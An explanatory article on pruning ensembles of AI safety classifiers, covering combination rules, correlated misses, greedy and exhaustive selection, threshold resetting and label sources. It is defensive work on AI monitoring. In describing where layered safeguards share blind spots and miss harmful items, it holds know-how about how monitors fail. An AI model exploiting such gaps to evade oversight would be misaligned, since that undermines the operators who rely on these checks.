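# Pruning an ensemble of safety classifiers after testing

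## Ensembles of safety classifiers and what pruning does to them

A safety classifier is a model that scores the text entering or leaving an AI system for harmfulness. When the score passes a threshold, the classifier flags the text, and the operator's software can block it or send it to a human reviewer. Operators often run several classifiers, called the members of an ensemble, on the same text and combine their results into one. An ensemble can catch harm that a single classifier would miss, but every member uses computing time on every text, and some improve detection very little. Pruning an ensemble means testing all the members on labelled examples, keeping a fixed subset and switching off the rest.

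### Inputs, scores and verdicts

A safety classifier can check a user's prompt, an AI model's response, or the two together. Qwen3Guard, a family of downloadable classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen group, is a fair example of current classifiers. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the main version takes in a written safety policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue so far. It outputs one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or self-harm. The operator chooses whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

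Many classifiers give each item a score and withhold the item if its score exceeds a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of an item y as S(y) and the threshold as τ, so the item passes if S(y) ≤ τ. Lowering τ catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. Some classifiers don't provide a score. A large language model prompted to accept or reject an item may return only its verdict, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail among the commercial services that keep their scores hidden. Operators therefore cannot average these services' scores with those of other classifiers.

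### Counting misses and false alarms

Testing a classifier takes items whose correct label the tester already knows. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 90 out of 135, or about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

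F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.77

Precision and F1 depend on the share of harmful items in the test batch, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because each comes from a single row of the table. If the same classifier is given 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 harmful items and 495 harmless ones. Precision drops from 67% to 15% (90 out of 585) and F1 from 0.77 to 0.26, although the classifier has not changed. An F1 from a test batch rich in harmful items is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic.

 

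F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four classifiers have similar average F1 scores, between 82.75 and 84.91 out of 100, but one of them, LLaDA-Guard, did substantially better than two of the others, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. For a safety ensemble, it is better to measure recall and the false positive rate separately, since missing a harmful item and blocking a harmless one are rarely equally bad.

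### Why operators run more than one

Combining classifiers helps when they fail on different items. Developers train them on different data, build them differently and write different policies for them, so their failures should differ somewhat.

Differences in policy are the easiest to see. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists the categories used by five commercial moderation services. OpenAI's list separates self-harm from instructions for it and the intent to commit it, Google's includes finance, politics and religion, and Perspective's covers little beyond threats, insults and other abusive language. Each benchmark also reflects a policy, so which classifier does better depends on whose definition of harm the tester adopts. In the Qwen Team's tests, WildGuard reached an F1 of 89.4 on the Aegis set of prompts and 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set, while the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's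 ShieldGemma scored 70.3 and 82.1.

A classifier can be weak in one field because of gaps in its training data. On the medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard each blocked more than 98% of the harmful items, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 6.4%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%, with almost no false positives. The paper attributes the missed items to the service's training data, which probably contained too few disguised medical requests.

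Classifier architectures range from large language models to small encoders, which are networks built to label text rather than write it. Nasrabadi (2024), in *JurEE Not Judges*, built an ensemble of small encoders for a bank's chatbots, each dedicated to one risk, such as attacks on the system or signs of a vulnerable customer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a less common design used at Anthropic, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. It also picks up signals that a separate text classifier does not, and the two together can be more robust than either alone.

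Classifiers that flag similar shares of answers can still disagree about which answers to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three classifiers on answers that language models had written with the help of retrieved documents. On average, Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. They agreed less closely on individual answers. Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 for the other two pairs. These figures do not show which classifier was right, because some disagreements occur when one classifier catches real harm and others when one raises a false alarm.

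### Three combination rules

Under the any-flag rule, the ensemble flags an item if at least one member does. Adding a member can never increase misses or reduce false alarms. Yang (2026) explains in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a harmful item gets through only if every layer fails, but a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm.

False alarms can add up quickly in an ensemble. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small chat model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. Tested one at a time, the safeguards led to refusals on between 8% and 39% of the prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. With all seven in place, the system refused 83%. The increase from 60% to 83% probably would not occur in an ensemble of pure classifiers, because two of the seven safeguards change the prompt or the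 model's instructions and so alter what the others process. The 60% figure is therefore more relevant here, and it is still high.

A majority vote flags an item when more than half the members do. If three members each miss 10% of harmful items and flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the any-flag rule misses 0.1% of harmful items but has a false positive rate of 14.3%. A majority vote misses 2.8% and has a false positive rate of 0.7%, better than any single member on both measures. However, it misses every harmful item that only one member catches, and specialists are included to catch such items. Adding a member can also increase misses. With a fourth member of the same quality, a majority requires three flags instead of two, and misses rise from 2.8% to 5.2%.

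The third rule averages the members' scores, with or without weights, and compares the result with one threshold. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combine several detectors of hate speech, rumours and extremism this way. A new member can raise or lower an item's average. A very high score from one member can put an item over the threshold when a vote would not have flagged it. A specialist that gives low scores to everything outside its field lowers the average for other kinds of harm. Averaging also requires scores on a common scale, since 0.7 from one model may mean something different from 0.7 from another.

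### Independent errors and shared errors

The arithmetic for the vote assumed independence, and a great deal hangs on that assumption. If three members each miss 10% of harmful items independently, all three miss the same item 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same items, the joint miss rate is 10%, and the second and third members have caught nothing extra. For two members with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

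P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two members' misses on the same inputs. If each member has a 10% miss rate, the joint miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1.

Yang measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled actions of the kind AI agents take with software tools, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Using judges from different vendors made their errors only slightly more independent.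 On a stricter count, which treats passing an action to a human as a miss, four judges together were equivalent to about 1.65 independent layers.

These results come from one set of rules, and the 1.3% is based on only seven items. Yang does not claim to have established independence, and nobody in the experiment was adapting attacks to the safeguards. The rule layer also missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases, mostly about cloud systems and infrastructure that the rules did not cover. Even if it were fully independent, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other member misses.

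Errors coincide partly because some items are hard for every model and partly because models resemble one another. Yang could not separate the two causes. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which did not test safety classifiers, found that models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they share characteristics or are more accurate. An ensemble of the top models on a leaderboard may therefore make many of the same errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that correlated errors limit how low an ensemble's error rate can go, so performance levels off even as models are added.

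A majority vote can do worse than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong answer, which let them outvote the ones that were right. A rule that flags an item when any classifier flags it would not miss harmful items this way, but it would raise more false alarms.

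Shared errors have one advantage under the any-flag rule, because overlapping false alarms block fewer harmless prompts in total. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, at least one of the seven safeguards refused 60% of the harmless prompts. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently, that figure would have been 81%. A member with unusual errors may therefore catch harm that the others miss but also block harmless text that they would allow.

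### Pruning as a sequence of steps

*Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes ensemble pruning as selecting a compact sub-ensemble that preserves or improves the performance of the full one. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on questions about images and found that several teams of two to four beat all six together. For safety classifiers, the possible improvement depends on the combination rule. Under an any-flag rule, where the ensemble flags an input if any member does, removing a member without changing thresholds can reduce false alarms and compute but cannot reduce misses.

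The operator first tests every member on batches of labelled items and stores each member's score on each item, because totals don't show which members catch the same items. The operator then calculates each member's recall, false positive rate and unique catches, which are the harmful items that the ensemble flags only because that member is in it. A change can raise a member's recall without adding unique catches. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules to the rule layer, the layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the pack caught nothing that the rule layer and three judges together still missed.

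Next the operator selects a subset, using one of several algorithms, and resets the thresholds, a step that is easy to forget. In the earlier example, dropping one of three any-flag members cuts the false positive rate from 14.3% to 9.8%. The operator can then lower the thresholds of the remaining two until each flags 7.4% of harmless items, which brings the ensemble back to 14.3%. This recovers the harmful items that only the dropped member caught if the remaining members scored them just under the old thresholds. A majority vote rule also needs to be reconsidered, since two members that disagree produce a tie. After these adjustments, the operator deploys the subset and switches the other members off.

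No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence on safety classifiers, so the evidence for and against it has to come from experiments on its parts and on similar systems.

Several other techniques resemble ensemble pruning in name or aim. Pruning inside a network removes weights or layers from one model. *Protect* (2025) reports that Meta made Llama Guard 4 this way from the larger Llama 4 Scout. Reweighting keeps every classifier running but changes how much each one counts, as in NVIDIA's Aegis, which *Opir* (2026) describes as an ensemble of safety experts that adjusts online. Per-input selection keeps the whole pool available and sends each input to the most suitable classifier, as in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). Distillation trains one new model to reproduce the ensemble's verdicts. The Qwen Team did something close to it when it labelled Qwen3Guard's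 training data by a vote of several larger models.

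## Choosing which members to keep

After testing, the operator has a table with one row for each labelled item and one column for each member. The operator can use it to compare how any subsets would have performed, without running a classifier again. The operator must still decide what makes one subset better than another and how to search for the best one.

### What to maximise

A safety ensemble exists to catch harm, so recall is the natural quantity to maximise. Two limits stop the search from buying recall at any price:

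maximise recall(S, τ), subject to FPR(S, τ) ≤ α and cost(S) ≤ B

Here S is the subset, τ is its set of thresholds, α is the highest false positive rate (FPR) the operator accepts, and B is the computing budget. Recall and FPR are measured on the ensemble's combined verdicts, because averaging the members' own rates would ignore how far their errors overlap.

F1 can favour a useless ensemble, although it looks simpler because it is a single number. Let p be the share of test items that are harmful. An ensemble that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If 80% of the items are harmful, its F1 is 0.89, while an ensemble with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.88. A search that maximised F1 would then pick the ensemble that blocks every user. If 1% of the items are harmful, the first ensemble scores 0.02 and the second scores 0.24.

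Many studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. Flagging everything gives an F1 of zero for harmless items, so its macro-F1 on the first batch is only 0.44. Macro-F1 therefore avoids rewarding that strategy, but it still weighs misses against false alarms at a rate the operator did not choose.

The search methods can optimise metrics other than F1. *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2004) describes a method that lets the user choose the metric, such as accuracy or mean precision, and tests it with ten metrics. *Optimizing to Arbitrary NLP Metrics using Ensemble Selection* (Munson, Cardie and Caruana, 2005) applies the idea to language tasks, where models are often trained to optimise something other than the metric that matters. An operator can likewise choose members to maximise the ensemble's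 recall at a fixed false positive rate.

### The best individuals can make a poor team

Suppose a batch has 100 harmful items, numbered 1 to 100. Member A catches items 1 to 80, member B catches 3 to 80 and member C catches 71 to 100. Their individual recalls are 80%, 78% and 30%. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, the subsets catch these numbers of items:

| Members kept | Any flag | Majority vote |
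|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| A and B | 80 | 78 |
| A and C | 100 | 10 |
| B and C | 98 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 78 |

Under the any-flag rule, the two best individual classifiers together catch 80 items, no more than A does alone. A and C together catch all 100. C has by far the lowest recall, but it is the most useful addition to A because it catches the 20 items that A misses.

Under a majority vote of all three, C adds nothing, because items 81 to 100 get only one vote out of three and items 71 to 80 already have the votes of A and B. The three together catch 78 items, two fewer than A alone. The operator has to choose the combination rule before choosing members, since the best subset for the same test results depends on the rule.

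In a vote, a member matters only where the others are nearly tied. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, measured how often this happens in the system that won a competition to detect harmful German tweets. For each of four tasks, nine fine-tuned language models vote, in three groups of three. Once five of the six voters in the first two groups agree, the third group cannot change the result. The third group could therefore affect only 3.5% to 7.1% of the tweets, depending on the task. It changed the decision on 71% of those tweets in one task and on 23% to 36% in the others. On the two yes-or-no tasks, most changes were from "harmless" to "harmful", so the third group's rare influence mainly raised recall.

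### Ranking, adding and removing

The simplest method ranks the members by individual score and keeps the top few. It doesn't account for overlap, so in the example it keeps A and B.

Greedy forward selection builds the subset one member at a time. It starts with the best individual member, adds whichever remaining member most improves the combined result, and repeats that step with the larger subset. In the example under the any-flag rule, the subset starts with A. B would add nothing and C would add 20, so C comes next. Caruana and colleagues used this approach to select from libraries of thousands of models.

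Backward elimination starts with the full ensemble and removes one member at a time, each time choosing the member whose loss does the least damage. With A, B and C under the any-flag rule, A has two unique catches, B has none and C has 20, so B is removed first. The operator must recount unique catches after each removal. If B were an exact copy of A, neither would have any unique catches, but removing both at once would cut the number of items the ensemble catches from 100 to 30.

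*A Study on Greedy Algorithms for Ensemble Pruning* (Partalas, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas, 2012) traces forward selection to Margineantu and Dietterich (1997) and cites Banfield et al. (2005) for backward elimination. Both searches can run to the end and then return the best subset found, which avoids fixing the number of members in advance. With nine members, either search scores 45 subsets.

All these methods can be tried on results from Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*. They built a harm detector called SIREN, a small network that reads the internal activations of a general-purpose language model. They trained one on each of four models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, and tested every combination of two, three and four detectors. Another small network, trained on separate validation data, combined the detectors' outputs. The table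 gives macro-F1, averaged over seven benchmarks, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama detector left out and then included:

| Other detectors in the ensemble | Without Llama 8B | With Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 1B | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 0.6B and Llama 1B | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 0.6B and Qwen 4B | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 4B | 87.3 | 86.5 |
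| Qwen 0.6B, Llama 1B and Qwen 4B | 87.7 | 87.4 |

Choosing members by individual score works badly here. The best two detectors, Qwen 4B and Llama 8B, score 85.2 together, which is lower than either one alone and the same as the worst pair. The best three score 86.5 together. An operator who considered only the top one, two, three or four detectors would keep all four, which together score 87.4.

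Forward selection starts with Qwen 4B, which scores 86.7. Adding Llama 1B raises the score to 87.3 and adding Qwen 0.6B raises it to 87.7, but then adding Llama 8B lowers it. Backward elimination removes Llama 8B first, and every further removal lowers the score. Both methods select the same three-detector ensemble, which is the best of all 15 options.

Jiao and colleagues suggest that detectors built on different model families tend to combine better than detectors from one family, but their figures give little support to this. The two same-family pairs average 86.4 and the four mixed pairs 86.05. The presence of Llama 8B explains the scores better. Adding it lowers the score in six of the seven comparisons, even though it is the second-best detector on its own.

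The experiment is similar to pruning a safety ensemble, but its detectors are four versions of one design, a network combines them instead of a vote or an any-flag rule, and macro-F1 doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed. The best trio also scores only 0.3 points higher than the full set, and picking the highest of 15 scores slightly overstates the winner's performance.

Partalas and colleagues compared the two search directions on a larger scale, but on ordinary data sets, without safety classifiers. In one experiment they trained 200 decision trees on each of 14 data sets and pruned them with 20 variants of greedy search. Forward selection kept about 25 trees on average and backward elimination about 58, with almost no difference in accuracy, which favours forward selection where running costs matter. Pruning barely improved accuracy. The best variant ranked slightly ahead of the full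 200 trees, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the worst ranked behind them. Partalas and colleagues attributed this to the trees being about equally good, which is less likely in an ensemble that mixes large language models, small encoders and specialists.

### What greedy selection guarantees

Greedy selection can miss the best subset. Suppose member D catches items 26 to 85, E catches 1 to 50 and F catches 51 to 100, and the operator wants to keep two of them under the any-flag rule. Forward selection picks D first because it catches 60 items, then E because it adds 25 more. D and E catch 85 items in total, while E and F would catch all 100.

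Under the any-flag rule with fixed thresholds, a new member's gain is the number of harmful items it catches that the current subset misses. That number can only shrink as the subset grows. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular, and Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection always works reasonably well on submodular functions of this kind.

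The argument is short. Let OPT be the number of harmful items that the best possible set of k members catches, and let gᵢ be the number that the greedy subset catches after i choices. Together, the k best members catch at least OPT − gᵢ items that the greedy subset still misses. At least one of those members must therefore catch (OPT − gᵢ)/k of them or more. Greedy selection takes the member with the largest gain, so its next gain is at least that big, and the shortfall shrinks accordingly:

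OPT − gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k)(OPT − gᵢ)

After k choices, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is less than OPT/e. The greedy subset therefore catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k members would catch. The guaranteed minimum is 75% for two members and 70% for three. Greedy selection reached 85% in the example with D, E and F. The bound holds even if members' errors are correlated, but only for the items in the test batch.

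Majority votes do not have diminishing returns. Huang, Shi and colleagues proved this in *ThriftLLM* (2025) for a weighted vote of language models on general classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. When two models disagree, their rule follows the more reliable one, so adding a second model never raises the chance of a correct answer above that of the better model, but adding a third can. With independent models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, accuracy is 80% with one or two models and 89.6% with three. A greedy search that stops as soon as a new member doesn't improve accuracy would therefore keep only one.

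Huang and colleagues run an extra greedy search that maximizes the probability that at least one model is right. This probability has diminishing returns as models are added, and it is never lower than the probability that the vote is right. They then compare the resulting subset with the one from an ordinary greedy search and with the best single model, and keep whichever does best under the real voting rule. The comparison is essential because a subset can do well on the first probability and still vote poorly. Between them, A and C catch every item in the first example, but a vote that needs both catches only 10.

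A limit on false positives also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the pool has one general classifier that catches 12 harmful items with a false positive rate of 5%, and ten specialists that each catch a different 10 items with a false positive rate of 0.5%. A search that always adds the classifier with the largest gain in recall picks the general classifier first. If the specialists' false alarms fall on items the general classifier doesn't flag, adding any of them would exceed the limit. The search therefore stops at 12 harmful items, although the ten specialists together would have caught 100 within the limit.

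Choosing members by their gain per unit of budget helps in that case but can fail in another, as Huang and colleagues show for a computing budget. Suppose the budget is 100 units. One member uses all 100 and catches 90 items, and another uses one unit and catches two. The search picks the second member first because it catches more per unit, and the first member then no longer fits. Comparing the search's result with the best single member that fits the budget, and keeping the better of the two, prevents this. For any-flag recall, it also restores a guarantee of 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%. The guarantee requires that the budget used by a set of members equal the sum of what each uses alone. This is roughly true of computing, but it is true of false positive rates only if the members' false alarms never overlap.

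### Selecting for disagreement

Some methods look directly for members that make different errors. Partalas and colleagues describe a measure, complementariness, that counts the items a candidate gets right and the current subset gets wrong. For harmful items under the any-flag rule, this count equals the gain in greedy selection. Another measure, concurrency, adds two points for each item that only the candidate gets right, adds one when both are right and subtracts two when both are wrong. Partalas and colleagues proposed a third measure, for majority votes, that gives the most weight to items on which the current members are almost evenly split. That fits what Steigerwald and colleagues found, since a new vote can change the result only on those items.

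The evidence for selecting members for diversity is mixed. Partalas and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Tang and colleagues, which concluded that diversity could not guide greedy selection. But in Partalas and colleagues' own tests on decision trees, all four diversity measures ranked ahead of plain accuracy, though by small margins. In a safety ensemble, measures that reward any disagreement could also favor a classifier that flags text at random, which would often disagree with the others but mostly raise false alarms.

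Steigerwald and colleagues selected for both individual quality and diversity. They trained 469 models and grouped them by base model, training method and the classes they were trained on. First they ranked the groups by score, favouring those whose scores rose and fell on different parts of the training data. Then they scored whole combinations under the majority vote and kept the best. The first step is crude because it compares only five scores per group, but the second tests the ensemble that will run. The resulting systems came first on all four tasks, though this doesn't show how much the search for diversity contributed. The highest internal score also didn't always identify the best system. On tweets about violence, the combination with the highest internal score (66.3) scored 51.1 on the hidden test, while one with an internal score of 57.2 scored 54.8.

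In an experiment at Anthropic, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of safety classifiers drawn from a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a small classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small classifier about a third of that size. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each pair, the researchers took a weighted average of the two raw scores and set the threshold so that the pair flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. They then measured the share of successful attacks that the pair missed.

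The probe and the small classifier did best together, and clearly better than either did alone. Combining the small and extra-small classifiers brought only a modest improvement, even though running both takes more compute than adding a probe. On the attack data, the scores of the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues take as the reason the pair did best.

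That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of individual performance. On its own, the probe nearly matched the small classifier and beat the extra-small one, so ranking by individual score would have selected the same pair. The researchers also tuned each pair's weights on the test set, which makes the pairs look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The tuning probably mattered little for the winning pair, because equal weights performed almost as well. The experiment is good evidence for combining a probe with an external classifier, but weaker evidence for choosing members by correlation alone.

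### Sparse weights and exhaustive search

If an ensemble uses a weighted vote or average, the operator can also prune it by finding weights that are mostly zero. Members with zero weight have no effect, so the operator can switch them off. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026), which was built for ensembles of decision trees, searches for the fewest non-zero weights that still reproduce the original ensemble's predictions. This is hard to solve exactly. Minimising the sum of the weights instead gives an easier problem, a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. This tends to push many weights to zero, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest members.

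Reproducing the original ensemble is a different aim from catching the most harm. For example, a majority vote of A, B and C catches items 3 to 80. B alone catches the same items, so on the harmful half of the batch the method would keep B and drop the other two. The pruned ensemble would then match the original on every harmful item, including the 22 that both miss. This approach suits an operator who trusts the full ensemble and wants the same verdicts for less money. An operator who wants better verdicts would do better to fit the weights to the labels.

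Others have searched for subsets with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine and alter the better candidates. *Genetic Algorithm Based Selective Neural Network Ensemble* (Zhou and colleagues, 2001) describes one for neural networks and compares it with averaging all the networks and with trying every subset. In *Ensembling Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002) showed theoretically that combining many of the available networks may be better than combining all of them, as most methods did at the time.

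Safety ensembles are usually small enough that every subset can be scored, so such shortcuts are unnecessary. Nine members have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty subsets, and an ordinary computer can score them all in seconds if the results for 10,000 test items are already in the table. This search finds the best subset under any combination rule and any limits on cost and false positives, without relying on a guarantee about greedy selection. Twenty members have 1,048,575 subsets, which is still manageable, but 30 have more than a billion. Trying so many subsets also makes it more likely that the best one scored highest by luck.

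Choosing thresholds along with members makes the search much larger. If each of nine members can be left out or used at any of ten thresholds, there are 11⁹ − 1, or about 2.4 billion, combinations with at least one member. Searching all the subsets and setting the thresholds for each one by a simple rule is more practical.

### Resetting the thresholds

A member's threshold suits the ensemble in which the operator set it. Under the any-flag rule, all the members share one allowance of false alarms, and removing a member frees part of it. If the limit for the whole ensemble is 1% and false alarms are independent, each member's own false positive rate can be as follows:

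| Ensemble | Highest rate for each member |
|---|---|
| Three members, any flag | 0.33% |
| Two members, any flag | 0.50% |
| One member | 1.00% |
| Three members, majority vote | 5.9% |
| Two members, both must flag | 10.0% |

Replacing a three-member majority vote with two members that must both flag an item calls for lower thresholds, because each member could then flag far more harmless text without the ensemble exceeding its false-positive limit.

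When an ensemble averages its members' scores, pruning can increase false alarms, because an average of a few scores varies more than an average of many. Suppose nine members give harmless items independent scores with the same normal distribution, and the threshold flags 1% of those items. After pruning to three members, the standard deviation of the average grows by a factor of √3, and the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless items. The increase would be smaller if the scores were correlated, but the operator cannot assume that the old threshold is safe.

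The operator should reset thresholds for every candidate subset during the search, as well as for the final choice. Otherwise the search compares subsets at different false positive rates, and under the any-flag rule larger subsets will seem to have better recall partly because they raise more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in their pairing experiment by setting every classifier and every pair to the same 0.1% false positive rate before comparing them.

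For averaged scores, the operator resets the threshold by computing the subset's average for each harmless test item and choosing a value that only the permitted share of those items exceeds. For the any-flag rule, the operator can first put the members on a common scale by replacing each score with the percentage of harmless test items that score at least as high. The ensemble flags an item when any member's percentage falls below a cutoff, and the operator raises the cutoff until the combined false positive rate reaches the limit. Unlike the figures in the table, this method accounts for the actual overlap between false alarms. It also gives every member the same false-alarm allowance, but if a specialist catches much more harm per false alarm than the others, the operator can do better by giving it a larger share.

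A service that returns only a verdict has no threshold to reset, so a pruned ensemble of mostly such services may be unable to use the allowance that pruning frees.

The new thresholds also depend on the harmless items used to set them. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier versions of Anthropic's system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The second rate was well below 0.1%, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks while staying within that limit.

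## Testing in batches and deciding when to stop

Every selection method above starts from a table of the members' verdicts on labelled items. Labels are expensive, so it makes sense to label items in batches and stop when further items would no longer change the decision. A batch of 1,000 labelled items run through nine members adds 9,000 verdicts to the table. Each batch should be a random sample of the same traffic. If the first batch were mostly about violence and the second mostly about fraud, stopping after the first would favour members that are good at detecting violence.

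### Who supplies the labels

Human reviewers often disagree about what is harmful. *Aegis* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA safety dataset in which at least three people labeled each item and agreed about 74% of the time. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people sorted items into hateful, offensive and neutral, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.50. Agreement can be even lower on rare harms such as scams, where kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. Raw agreement on scams exceeded 97%, but largely because scams were rare.

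Random label errors shrink the measured differences between members without favouring any of them. When 10% of labels are wrong at random, a five-point gap in accuracy appears as four points, and the operator needs about 56% more items to detect it. Having several people label each item reduces these errors but leaves money for fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a framework for choosing between more items and more raters per item.

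A policy team can supply labels that follow the operator's own rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar process that isn't specific to safety. Senior experts write the standards, and a largely separate pool of raters applies them. A senior expert settles each disagreement, and when raters keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises the labelling instructions. If this happens during a batched test, the team has to relabel the earlier batches, or the classifiers' scores will be based on two different policies.

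A large language model acting as judge is the cheapest source of labels, but it tends to make one kind of error more than the other. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge labelled as unsafe 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, and missed only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe. With those error rates, a judge given a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, would label about 222 as harmful, and 123 of those would be harmless. Measured against these labels, a perfect member, which flags exactly the 100 harmful items, would have a recall of 44%. A member that wrongly flags many of the same harmless items as the judge would score far better.

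Judges' performance depends heavily on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six models the same queries. On queries about violence and similar harms, every judge rated fewer than 10% safe. On queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81% across judges. Judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers translated or paraphrased a response.

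Other results are more favourable to model judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), on a sample of 80 items, model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a judge's labels differed from human ones on 13.6% of an older hate-speech set and 12.4% of a newer sample. This level of agreement may be good enough to discard a very weak member, but not to choose between two members a few points apart.

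People can check part of a batch and use the results to correct the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let p be the share of a member's verdicts that the judge marks correct, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct verdict, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The member's true accuracy θ is then:

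θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a member that is right 90% of the time gets a raw score of 84%, which the formula corrects to 90%. The operator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from the human-checked items. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such items can be enough for an interval less than ten points wide when the judge is this accurate.

The correction can mislead if it uses the same pair of values for every member. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones (q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09) but did better on the other model's (0.38). In one comparison, a shared correction made the better model look like the worse one, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The same could happen with safety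 classifiers, because a judge will tend to accept the errors of a member that resembles it. Separate corrections require no extra labels here, because all the members process the same items and one human-checked sample can supply values for each of them.

### Exponential weighting

Exponential weighting uses the test results to keep a running weight for each member, starting at 1. After each item, the operator multiplies each member's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss measures how wrong the member's verdict was and η, the learning rate, controls how fast the weights change. The loss can be 1 for any error and 0 otherwise, or it can be larger for a miss than for a false alarm.

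With η = 0.05, each error cuts a member's weight by about 5%. If one member has a total loss of 10 and another 20, their weights are 0.61 and 0.37, so the better one holds 62% of the total. If the losses are 100 and 200, the better one holds 99.3%. The split depends only on the difference between the losses, so losses of 1,000 and 1,010 also give 62% and 38%. The order of the items doesn't matter, and an operator can update once per batch using each member's total loss.

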